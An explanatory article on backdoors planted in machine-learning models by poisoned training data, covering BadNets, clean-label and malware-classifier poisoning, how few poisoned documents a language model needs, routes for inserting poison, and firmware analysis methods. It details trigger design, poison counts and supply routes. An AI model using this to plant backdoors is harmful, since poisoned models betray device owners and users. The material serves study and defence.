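# Backdoors planted by poisoned training data, and how they are found and repaired in device firmware

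## What a backdoored model is and what firmware contains

A backdoor is a way past a system's ordinary checks that someone has deliberately added without the knowledge of the people who rely on the system. The familiar kind is written in program code, such as a fixed password that a manufacturer puts in a router's login routine. Anyone who learns the password can enter every router of that model. Machine learning allows another kind, in which someone tampers with the examples a model learns from and so trains it to respond in a chosen way to a chosen signal, without changing the device's code. Cameras, vehicles, routers and medical devices can all carry such a model in their firmware, the software that a device keeps in permanent memory.

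### Weights, training and triggers

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph of a face "resident" or "stranger". Many classifiers are neural networks, which pass the input through a series of layers. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced backdoor poisoning, gives the output of layer i as aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). The layer takes the numbers aᵢ₋₁ from the previous layer, multiplies them by its weights wᵢ, adds constants bᵢ (the biases) and applies a fixed non-linear function φ. The last layer produces a probability for each class, and the classifier chooses the most probable one.

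A training program goes through labelled examples and adjusts the network's weights and biases to shrink the gap between its answers and the labels. The result is a long table of numbers, often millions of them. Developers usually judge the network by counting its correct answers on labelled examples they kept out of training.

That procedure relies on the examples being correct. Data poisoning means altering or adding training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. According to the attack taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025), the attacker needs to control only a subset of the data. A trigger is the input feature that switches on the hidden behaviour, such as a patch, a phrase or a pattern. Gu and colleagues used a yellow Post-it note, among other things. Their network mistook a stop sign with a special sticker for a speed-limit sign, while its accuracy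 on ordinary images fell by less than 1%. NIST also cites work in which researchers poisoned face-recognition systems using sunglasses and earrings as triggers. The result is a learned backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger that training has stored in the model's weights. A code backdoor, by contrast, is a hidden access route in a program's instructions, like the router password.

A hypothetical door camera recognises a house's residents and unlocks the door for them. Its maker bought some of the training photographs from a supplier, and someone there tampered with them. The camera works correctly on every face the maker tries, but when a certain printed patch is visible, the model outputs "resident" no matter who is holding it.

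Two numbers describe a model like this. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants:

attack success rate = triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label ÷ all triggered inputs tested

Suppose the camera's model labels 970 of 1,000 ordinary photographs correctly, and reports "resident" for 380 of 400 photographs of strangers holding the patch. Its clean accuracy is 97% and its attack success rate is 95%. The 400 photographs should all show strangers, because "resident" is the correct label for a resident holding the patch, and including residents would inflate the attack success rate. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) likewise counts only test inputs whose true class differs from the attacker's target.

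### Attacks that resemble it

Some poisoning has no trigger and only makes a model worse. Khan and Abusaqer compared this kind with a backdoor, using small images of handwritten digits. For the first, they gave wrong labels to a random share of the training images. For the backdoor, they stamped a white three-by-three-pixel square into the corner of some images and relabelled those as one fixed class. With a tenth of the training images poisoned, wrong labels cut the accuracy of a logistic regression classifier (a simple linear model) from 90.05% to 85.90%. The backdoored classifier kept an accuracy of 89.80% and assigned 98.89% of the stamped test images to the attacker's class.

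A developer who watches accuracy would probably notice a loss of four points but would have no reason to notice a loss of a quarter of a point. The four-point loss also depends on the model. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost only 0.35 points to the wrong labels and 0.30 to the backdoor, which then worked on every stamped image. For that model, accuracy was almost useless as a warning of either attack. The important result is the gap between the small loss of accuracy and the backdoor's high success rate. The success rates themselves should not be assumed for a porch camera, because the experiment used 8,000 training images, simple classifiers and a conspicuous trigger that never moved.

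An adversarial example is an input that somebody alters after training so that the model gets it wrong. It requires no poisoning, and Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as exploiting "bugs in non-malicious models". Someone could attack a door camera with an unpoisoned model this way, by searching for a printed pattern that the model misclassifies. The attacker would have to use whatever pattern the search found, whereas a poisoner picks the patch in advance and can pick an inconspicuous one. But the poisoner has to act twice, first to tamper with the training photographs and later to present the patch at the door. NIST calls backdoor attacks the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

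A planted backdoor and an adversarial weakness that nobody planted can look identical from the outside. A single patch that repeatedly fools a camera could be exploiting either one. Gu and colleagues mention earlier work on adversarial patterns that, without a backdoor, caused errors on many different images and even across networks of different design. A single successful attack therefore isn't enough to show how the weakness came about.

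Attackers can also put a backdoor into a model without poisoning its training data. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, lists malicious code and direct changes to the weights as other methods. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) treats poisoning as the common route among several. An attacker who controls the whole training process can do more than one who supplies some of the training photographs.

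Malicious code inside a model file is different from a backdoor learned in training, although news reports may use "malicious model" for either. Developers often exchange models in pickle, a Python format whose files contain instructions for rebuilding the model as well as its numbers. The computer carries out those instructions when it loads the file, and an attacker can include a call to any function, such as one that runs a system command. The code therefore runs before the model has classified anything, and it doesn't need a trigger in a photograph.

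Pickle remains common. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found pickle models in 44.9% of all popular repositories that existed in March 2025 on Hugging Face, the largest public model collection. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Because the two figures cover different repositories, the difference between them does not measure a fall within the same group.

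Scanners for such files have improved. Qin and colleagues built one that examines what a file does while it loads. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test set, with a false positive rate (the share of clean models or programs that a detector wrongly flags) of 0.7%. There are also safer file formats. The best known, SafeTensors, holds only the values of the weights, so it contains no instructions to abuse. This protects well against malicious code but doesn't stop a learned backdoor, which is stored in the weights themselves.

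### What is in a firmware image

A firmware image is the file a maker writes to a device's permanent memory, containing the device's code, settings and any models. *Backdoor Detection Systems for Embedded Devices* (Thomas, 2018) describes two forms a firmware image can take.

Routers, cameras and similar devices mostly run a cut-down Linux. A small program called the bootloader starts first and loads the operating system's kernel. The kernel sets up the drivers for sensors and other hardware, then starts the first ordinary programs from the file system, which has folders and files much like a laptop's. These programs run start-up scripts that launch everything else. Thomas reproduces one internet camera's start-up script, which sets up temporary storage, makes folders for logs and lock files, and starts a web server. The script also contains a disabled line that would have loaded a webcam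 driver.

Such leftovers are normal. Thomas found that many programs in a firmware image never run. Of 92 images he collected from manufacturers' websites, only 23 contained start-up scripts showing which programs would run. Presumably a model file in an image may also be one the device no longer uses. Images also lack some information, because many devices keep the owner's settings, such as the Wi-Fi passphrase, in a separate region of memory.

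A device that recognises people needs other parts besides the model. In the hypothetical door camera, an application takes frames from the image sensor and passes them to an inference runtime, a general-purpose library with no code specific to faces. The runtime reads the model file, carries out the multiplications layer by layer, and returns a label. The application unlocks the door if the label is "resident", and it has no code that deals with patches.

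The model file in the camera also differs from the one that training produced. The original, or reference model, had floating-point weights. The maker converted these to 8-bit integers to produce the deployed model, which the camera runs. This conversion, called quantization, saves memory and time.

Smaller devices often have no file system. A microcontroller, a cheap single-chip computer with little memory, typically runs a single binary in which the application, drivers and runtime are compiled together. If there is a model, it is usually a block of constants in that binary, with no file name or folder to identify it. Thomas points out that general methods of analysis do much worse on such firmware because the software differs radically between types of device. He restricted his work to Linux devices, citing an estimate that they made up 86% of the market. That estimate dates from 2018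 or earlier and is a poor guide to devices that run models today.

### A definition by components

People use the word "backdoor" loosely, so a definition helps in comparing the two kinds. In their 2018 conference paper *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon define a backdoor as an intentional construct in a system that compromises its expected security by giving access to functions or information that should be privileged. Its four components are an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state. Once the trigger is satisfied, the payload takes the system to the privileged state. By their definition, the backdoor is also present, at least in part, in both the system as its developer understands it and the system as it actually is, but absent from the system the user expects.

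One of their real cases is a hard-coded password in a 3S Vision network camera, which makes a convenient partner for the invented one.

| Component | 3S Vision camera, hard-coded password | Door camera, learned backdoor (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Input source | Network connection to the web interface | Image sensor |
| Trigger | Comparison with a fixed username and password | Printed patch in view |
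| Payload | Jump from the successful comparison to the logged-in state | Shift of the model's output to "resident" |
| Privileged state | Logged in as a legitimate user | Door unlocked |

The password is a straightforward case because its trigger is a yes-or-no test, and an analyst can point to the instruction that performs the test and the branch that follows.

The matches in the right-hand column are only approximate. Thomas and Francillon model a trigger as a function that returns true or false, but the patch shifts the network's scores by degrees, and a patch that is tilted or half covered may not shift them enough. In their model, a payload begins with a transition that is either written into the program or made possible by a bug such as a buffer overflow. The network has neither kind of transition. It performs the same sequence of multiplications on every frame, with or without the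 patch. The branch that unlocks the door is a legitimate part of the application, and the residents use it every day.

The privileged state also comes from the application. If the maker had used the same model only to sort holiday photographs, the patch would still produce the wrong label but would not give anyone access to anything. Similarly, a car that misreads the stop sign in Gu and colleagues' example is dangerous, but the error gives nobody access. Read strictly, the definition covers a learned backdoor only where the device attaches some privilege to the label. It seems better to stretch the definition than to conclude that the stop-sign network has no backdoor.

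Intention is the hardest criterion to apply. The maker of the door camera neither intended the backdoor nor knew about it. Thomas and Francillon allow for manufacturers who unknowingly ship a third party's backdoor, so one can treat the poisoner as the developer whose view counts. It is harder to show that there was a poisoner. For code, they take an explicit path from trigger to payload as proof of intent, and they call a backdoor deniable if it could pass for an accidental bug. A learned backdoor is closer to the deniable kind. NIST reports a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features in the data. An honestly trained door camera might respond to a particular porch sign because the sign hung behind many of the residents in their training photographs. To tell that accident from a planted patch,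 an investigator would need to know something about the training data and who supplied it.

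## How poisoned training data plants a trigger

A poisoner can plant a trigger without changing the training program. The program that trains the hypothetical door camera to recognise residents will also train it to respond to the patch, because it handles every labelled photograph in the same way. It runs each one through the network and computes the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the label. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction of change in each weight that would raise the loss, and moves each weight a small step the other way. If a photograph shows a stranger holding the patch and its label is "resident", the loss is large at first, so the program takes larger steps towards weights that produce "resident" for that photograph.

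### Why clean accuracy stays high

Those steps could change the network in two ways. They might make it more likely to output "resident" for strangers in general, but that would raise the loss on the maker's clean photographs of strangers, and the steps taken on those would reverse the change. Or they might make it respond to the patch, which every poisoned photograph contains. The clean photographs have no patch, so the steps taken on them do little to reverse that response, and it builds up across the poisoned photographs. In effect, the poisoned data adds a second training objective that applies only when the patch is in view. It hardly conflicts with the first, so a network with enough weights can meet both.

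*Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the same process geometrically. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs with a boundary. The poisoned examples form a dense cluster in that space, and training bends the boundary so that the cluster falls on the side the attacker wants. This is easiest where few clean examples lie nearby, or where the classifier's confidence was already low. Hardly any ordinary photographs contain the attacker's patch, so that part of the space has almost no clean examples.

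A small amount of poisoned data also does little general damage, for a reason unrelated to triggers. At the end of clean training the loss is near a minimum, where a small change in the weights barely raises it. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove that if the loss is smooth enough and has a well-defined minimum, poisoning a fraction ε of the data moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε and raises the clean loss by an amount proportional to ε². Halving the poison would then cut the damage to a quarter. In their own language models, however, the damage grew with a non-integer power of ε, so at least one of the assumptions must fail in practice. They also measured only general quality and tested no trigger. Direct measurements are better evidence that clean accuracy stays high. For example, Khan and Abusaqer's backdoored logistic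 classifier lost a quarter of a point.

### A toy calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a simple classifier adds up the evidence in a photograph to get a score s, and outputs "resident" with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Every photograph of a stranger without the patch scores −3, which is a probability of about 5%. Another input, x, is 1 when the patch is in view and 0 when it isn't. A stranger holding the patch scores −3 + v, where v is the weight on x and starts at zero. The training program goes through the examples once, changes v after each one with a step size of 0.1, and leaves the other weights fixed.

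The usual loss for such a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label. The gradient for v is then (p − y)x, where p is the classifier's probability of "resident" and y is 1 if the label is "resident" and 0 otherwise. A clean photograph has x = 0, so its gradient is exactly zero, whatever its label. A poisoned photograph has x = 1 and y = 1, which gives the update

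v ← v + 0.1 × (1 − p)

The first poisoned photograph raises v by about 0.095, because p is only 0.047. By the time the triggered score reaches 0, the steps have shrunk to 0.05, and at +3 they are down to 0.005. Adding them up gives the approximate number n of poisoned examples that bring the triggered score from −3 to some higher score S:

n ≈ 10 × [(S + 3) + e^S − e^(−3)]

| Score of a stranger with the patch | Probability of "resident" | Poisoned examples needed |
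|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | about 40 |
| +3 | 95% | about 260 |
| +5 | 99% | about 1,560 |

The number of clean photographs doesn't appear in the formula, so the patch works just as well whether the maker has 10,000 of them, making the 260 poisoned ones 2.5% of the data, or 10 million, making them 0.0026%. The attacker may need fewer than 260, because a score slightly above 0 already makes "resident" the more probable label, and the examples after that mostly add confidence.

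### What the calculation leaves out

Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The share of poisoned examples then matters, because v shrinks on clean examples too but grows only on poisoned ones. Suppose each step removes one ten-thousandth of v. If one example in 100 carries the trigger, growth and shrinkage balance at a triggered score of about +0.6, a probability of roughly 65%. If one in 1,000 does, they balance near −2.1, or 11%, and further training on the same mixture won't help the attacker.

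Forgetting has a similar effect. In the toy model, v keeps its value once it has grown. In a neural network, the response to a trigger depends on weights that also serve other purposes, and later training steps on clean examples can change those weights. Experiments have found widely varying speeds for this change.

The toy model also gives the patch its own weight, whereas a real network detects the patch using the same edge and colour features it uses for faces and door frames. If ordinary photographs of strangers contain something similar, such as a white parcel label, training on those correctly labelled photographs will weaken the network's response to the patch. Clean data can also help the attacker.

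In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which clean examples strengthened a backdoor. In one experiment, they took a small network that could already read handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and labelled 7. The training data also included correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. Afterwards, the patch made the network read only 9.8% of test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7s. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, the network still mistook at most 0.3% of those test digits for 7s.

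The extra images helped because they resembled the poisoned ones. Adding the same number of ordinary 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the figure to 6.2%. In the original data, the label 7 always came with both a low digit and a patch, so the network could lower its loss by responding to either. The extra images were low digits with correct labels, so a low digit alone no longer predicted the label 7. The toy example could not show this because it held every weight fixed except the patch's.

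Clarke and colleagues also offer a formula for the share L of the poisoned behaviour that a trigger brings out:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task (a) or to the trigger (c). With the values Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. Their experiment with a language model of 8 billion parameters (weights and biases) showed a similar pattern. The behaviour was answering in German when the prompt contained a certain name. The model did this 0% of the time after training on the 5,000 poisoned examples and 72% of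 the time once they had added 100,000 clean ones.

The formula is a hypothesis about the mechanism and does not explain every result. Given enough poison, one model learned the trigger with no clean data. When poisoned examples became so sparse that a training batch contained fewer than one on average, more clean data weakened the backdoor again. The German behaviour appeared only with an update rule that adapts the step size for each weight, never with the plain rule that the toy model uses. Still, the practical consequence seems sound. A camera maker could train a model on a supplier's photographs alone, find no backdoor, and then create one by mixing those photographs with its own. That also complicates any plan to filter the data before retraining.

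The toy stops at the reference model, too, although some attackers prepare backdoors that appear only after quantization.

### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

Language models are a good test of whether the number of poisoned samples or their share of the training data matters, because developers train larger models on more text. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The paper reports the largest test so far of poisoning in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter,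 a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions and ran every combination three times. The documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the phrase but write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

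The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 or 500, it worked at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The results were similar even though 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035%, about twenty times as much, for the 600-million-parameter model on its standard amount of text. The models learned the backdoor at about the same point in training, after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents. The study did not test any number between 100 and 250, so the minimum may be lower than 250.

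In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. They resumed its training from the halfway point and varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%. Success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. However, the model needed more of them when many were packed into the same batch, the group of examples that the program combines into one step. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate steps with poisoned examples. In the toy, too, if the program averaged 40 poisoned examples into a single step, v would rise by 0.095 instead of 3.

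They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a general language model into an assistant. The trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. In GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, the language switch needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an attack success rate of 80%, whether the data set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which is the step size in the toy, mattered more. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number needed to pass 80% from 90 to 20. The toy's formula correctly predicts a decrease but overestimates its size, giving a sixteenfold drop.

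All this data contained plenty of contrast. In the Llama experiments, every poisoned request was paired with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and was met with a refusal. In pretraining, the poisoned documents opened with ordinary text like that found throughout the rest of the corpus. Given what Clarke and colleagues found, that contrast may partly explain why a few hundred documents were enough.

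Poisoning during pretraining had little effect on clean performance. The poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard tests. A Llama model fine-tuned on poisoned data fell from 95% to 75% accuracy on one set of science questions, but a version fine-tuned without any poison fell further, to 50%, so the fine-tuning itself caused the drop. The researchers checked only 100 questions per test.

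Souly and colleagues also looked at what happens when clean training continues after the poison stops:

- In pretraining, the language switch faded slowly over at least 1,700 further steps. Three poisoned mixtures that all started with near-perfect success faded at different rates, and the researchers did not feel able to explain why from three cases.
- In fine-tuning, when all the poison came first, 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate close to zero.
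- Training directly against the behaviour worked much faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate of the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. To do this, a developer would have to know what the hidden behaviour was.

So forgetting is real, but nobody could read off from these results how much clean training a given model needs.

The study's best-known figure, 250 poisoned documents, is for a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, which requires no skill and is easy to measure during pretraining. The researchers tested compliance with harmful requests only in fine-tuning, trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters, and did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the full process of turning a model into an assistant. They described more complex behaviours as an open question.

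A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up part of that question in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, then turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer, using only clean data in the later stages. The backdoor survived this later training when 0.1% of the pretraining corpus, about 500,000 documents, was poisoned. The largest model took the attacker's harmful action at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts for one kind of trigger and on 10.5% for another. When Hu and colleagues cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, still ten times as many as had been enough to make models produce gibberish, the weaker kind of trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single run. It remains unproven that a near-constant number of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor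 for harmful actions.

The effect of model size is also unsettled. Larger models were more vulnerable in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They poisoned pretraining data to make models favour one company over a rival, without any trigger. After fine-tuning on clean data, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The two studies differ in the behaviours, the poison and the model sizes they tested, and extending either trend to models many times larger would be rash.

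These counts don't apply to a camera, whose classifier is far smaller and does a different job. They still give the maker reason not to assume that a supplier is harmless just because it contributed a tiny share of the training photographs.

### Changed labels and correct labels

The supplier in the door-camera example changed the labels on photographs of strangers to "resident". This is changed-label poisoning, which Gu and colleagues also used in their 2017 *BadNets* attack. *BadNets* assumed an attacker with a great deal of control. According to Severi and colleagues, Gu's group considered a contractor who carries out the whole training for a customer, and a publisher whose finished model the customer adapts. The contractor's customer can only test the model on held-out examples, and the model will pass that test.

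A reviewer may notice changed labels. Clean-label poisoning avoids this risk by keeping every label correct. The supplier would photograph actual residents holding the patch and label them "resident".

The trigger is much harder to plant this way because the face already accounts for the label, which leaves very little loss for the patch to reduce. In the toy model, suppose a resident scores +3 without the patch. The classifier already gives the label a 95% probability, so the first poisoned photograph raises v by only 0.005, about a twentieth of what a mislabelled stranger would add. Repeating this calculation shows that the attacker needs about 3,900 examples instead of 40 to raise a stranger with the patch to a score of 0, and about 81,000 instead of 260 to reach +3.

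Turner and colleagues addressed this problem for images in 2019. According to Clarke and colleagues, they weakened the natural features of the poisoned images so that the model would rely more on the trigger. In malware detection, an attacker usually has to work with correct labels. Security companies train classifiers to separate malicious programs from benign ones, often using programs from shared collections to which anyone can submit files. A panel of antivirus engines labels the programs, so an attacker can choose the files but not their labels. Severi and colleagues therefore studied attackers who submit harmless programs carrying a trigger. The engines correctly label them benign, the classifier learns to associate the trigger with benign programs, and the attacker later puts the same trigger into malware.

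The researchers used 800,000 Windows programs, each given to the classifier as a list of 2,351 features. They planted a trigger, made of particular values in eight of those features, in 1% of the training data, or thousands of files. The classifier then let through more than 97% of the malware carrying the trigger. The researchers chose the trigger's features with a tool that estimates how much each feature influences a classifier's decisions, so they began with features that already influenced those decisions. They also built a program that adds the trigger to real Windows files without breaking them, which shows that the attack isn't limited to lists of feature values.

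Later attacks were less successful against a different type of detector, neural networks that read a program's raw bytes and find their own features. In 2023 D’Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues, in *Lookin’ Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors*, tried to plant a fixed sequence of bytes as a trigger in two such networks, MalConv and AvastNet, while updating them with new data. The table gives the share of malware that each network missed in the most successful attempts.

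| Update data | AvastNet | MalConv |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 1% | 4% |
| Trigger in benign files, correct labels | 39.4% | 8.5% |
| Trigger in malware, labels changed to benign | 90% | 91% |

The attack on MalConv practically failed. Even with 30% of the data poisoned with a 2,000-byte trigger, it succeeded only 8.5% of the time, and the network would have missed 4% of the malware anyway. The researchers think the networks' pooling layers, which pass on only the strongest responses from earlier layers, discarded the response to the trigger before it could influence the result.

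The changed-label attack worked, but at the rates in the table it noticeably lowered accuracy on clean files, by 4.4 points for AvastNet and 7.4 points for MalConv compared with before the update. A more cautious version of the attack didn't reduce detection of ordinary malware and had success rates of 82% and 79%, respectively. High clean accuracy is common in successful attacks, but it isn't guaranteed when the attacker poisons nearly a third of the data.

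D'Onghia and colleagues eventually made the attack work on MalConv with correct labels. Instead of fixed bytes, they used a pattern in the network's internal features, which many different byte sequences can produce. An attacker who knew the whole network reached a 100% success rate with only 32 poisoned files, 0.1% of the update data. An attacker who knew the design but neither the weights nor the training data had to poison 9% of the data to reach 32%. The attacker's knowledge of the model seems to matter far more when the labels are correct than when the attacker can change them.

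The attack needed slightly less poison when the harmless files were ones that the current detector wrongly flagged as malware. This fits the toy example, because the loss on such files is large and so the training steps are large too. Vendors have good reason to feed their false alarms back into training, so those files are worth checking more closely than most.

### Where an attacker can reach the data

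Web pages are the most open route for poisoned data. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in a language model's training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use. They then placed test comments in stored copies of such pages, to avoid tampering with live sites. Of these comments, 71.9% survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of the survivors passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall estimate of about 0.13%. Online advertisements could not get in because their content does not appear in the text that the crawler saves.

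At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final data would have to post on about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. But the figure combines two different kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues' comments were natural-looking questions and answers averaging under 40 words, whereas the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study were long and mostly gibberish. Graf and colleagues also found that when a developer has another model rewrite the training text, as some now do, gibberish attacks stop working, while about two-thirds of the false claims in more natural text survive.

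Web text is of little use for training a door camera, and an attacker's routes into a device maker's data are probably more limited. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but they add that researchers have studied this route less than the web. Staff who label data are even better placed to poison it. D'Onghia and colleagues call them a weak point for antivirus companies, because a dishonest employee can change labels and may also control the training.

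Anyone can submit files to the shared malware collections. Attackers can also poison training data through products that learn from their users. Many antivirus programs send unfamiliar files from the customer's computer to the vendor for analysis, so an attacker can install one and let it collect the poisoned files.

A camera that sends photographs to its maker for retraining could be attacked the same way, because anybody can stand in front of it. But if a reviewer correctly labels a stranger holding the patch as "stranger", training on that photograph weakens the trigger. In the toy example, once the triggered score has reached 0, one such photograph lowers v by 0.05, as much as one more poisoned photograph would raise it. The attacker would therefore need a real resident to hold the patch, or some influence over the labels.

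## How analysts find backdoors in firmware code

Analysts searched firmware for backdoors long before devices carried machine-learning models, and their methods are designed for code. They look for a path from an input that an outsider controls to an action that only a trusted user should be able to take, such as logging in or running a command. A firmware image may hold hundreds of programs, and the analyst rarely has the source code. Analysts usually start with steps that take little effort and move on to more demanding ones, so an obvious backdoor may turn up early.

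### From the image to readable code

The easiest way to obtain a firmware image is to download it from the maker's website. If the maker doesn't publish one, the analyst can buy the device and copy the contents of its memory chip, or break into the running device and copy its files. A downloaded image may differ from the version on a device that someone bought years ago.

An unpacking tool then searches the image for byte patterns that mark the start of known formats, such as a compressed kernel or file system, and extracts what follows. This step fails on encrypted firmware because encryption hides those patterns. The device has to decrypt its own firmware before running it, so the analyst may be able to get the key from the hardware or copy the decrypted files from a running device. Either can take longer than the rest of the analysis.

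After unpacking the image, the analyst lists the programs, user accounts, start-up scripts and firewall rules to learn which services run and which accept connections from outside. A remote-access service that the manual doesn't mention deserves immediate attention. File names prove little, since a developer can call a program anything. The scripts may also be missing, as they were from most of the images Thomas collected.

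Analysts next look inside the programs. One example comes from BinaryAudit, a benchmark from the software company Quesma that tests whether AI agents can find backdoors in compiled programs. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) describe adding a backdoor to the web server lighttpd. The backdoor made the server run the contents of a certain undocumented request header as a command. An agent using Claude Opus 4.5 found it within five minutes, by a route that a human analyst might also take.

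The agent began with strings, the stretches of readable text in a program file. It searched them for words such as "shell" and "backdoor", then for suspicious addresses and passwords, and found nothing. A string search takes seconds and can expose a hard-coded password, but a programmer who expects this search can encrypt the text or split it into pieces.

The agent then listed the imported functions, which a program uses from shared libraries. Their names usually remain even when a developer has removed the names of the program's own functions, because the device uses them to link the program to its libraries. One of lighttpd's 26 libraries imported popen, a function that runs shell commands. This was only a lead, because many harmless programs also run shell commands. Firmware built as a single binary, with its libraries compiled in, may have no import list.

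The agent used a decompiler to find out what the call was for. A disassembler turns a program's bytes into processor instructions, and a decompiler also reconstructs something resembling source code. The agent traced the call to a function named li_check_debug_header, saw that the command came from the incoming request, and confirmed that the main program used the function. The function's name had survived compilation, and the agent counted it as evidence. In stripped firmware, the analyst sees only labels the decompiler made up, such as FUN_00130550, and the compiler may have merged or rearranged the original functions.

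The choice of decompiler matters too. Grabowski and colleagues used Ghidra, a free tool developed by the US National Security Agency, to open Caddy, a 50 MB web server written in the Go language. Ghidra took 40 minutes to load the file and then gave incorrect results. The commercial tool IDA Pro loaded it in five minutes and produced usable code. The researchers left Go programs out of the benchmark for this reason.

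### Running the firmware

Programs in routers and cameras are often compiled for processors that an analyst's computer doesn't have. An emulator such as QEMU translates the instructions, so the analyst can start the program, send it requests and watch which files it opens. Emulation often fails because the program needs hardware that the emulator doesn't provide. The door camera's application, for example, might wait forever for frames from its image sensor. The analyst can sometimes write a substitute for the missing part, and otherwise needs the real device.

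Fuzzing automates the testing. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs, and the common "graybox" kind saves inputs that reach new code and alters them further. Fuzzing works poorly on slow programs and complicated input formats. Fuzzers also normally detect faults by watching for crashes, and a well-written backdoor doesn't cause any. A fuzzer could therefore send the backdoor's secret password without reporting it.

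An analyst with a real device can also put it on an isolated network and record its traffic. The recording may show the device trying to contact an unexpected server, even before anyone has understood the code. Encryption hides the contents of messages but usually not the address they go to. A backdoor that waits for someone to contact it sends nothing until then, so a recording without suspicious traffic is weak evidence that the device has no backdoor.

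### The tools of 2013 to 2017

Several research groups have tried to automate the search for backdoors, and *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) counts four earlier tools. Weasel (2013) sent test inputs to servers to locate the code that handled logins and commands. An analyst then had to inspect that code. The other three tools were each based on a different idea of what a backdoor looks like.

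Firmalice (2015) looks for ways round a login. The analyst marks a point in the program that only a logged-in user should reach, such as the code that changes the password. The tool works backwards to collect the instructions that can affect whether the program gets there. It then runs those instructions with symbols in place of inputs to work out the conditions an input must meet, and solves them. If the solution is a fixed password that anyone could read out of the firmware, the analyst has found a backdoor. But the analyst first has to reverse-engineer the program by hand to find the right point to mark.

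Stringer (2017) looks for fixed text that a program compares with its input, and ranks each string by how much the program's behaviour depends on the comparison. A hard-coded password that unlocks a whole administration menu should come near the top. The tool is fast because it doesn't run the program, but it misses backdoors whose trigger isn't a string of the expected kind. The ranking also doesn't show why a string is there. Stringer's developers had reported hard-coded credentials in TRENDnet firmware as "additional functionality", but Kokkonis and colleagues found that the credentials were a harmless workaround for users who had left their login details empty.

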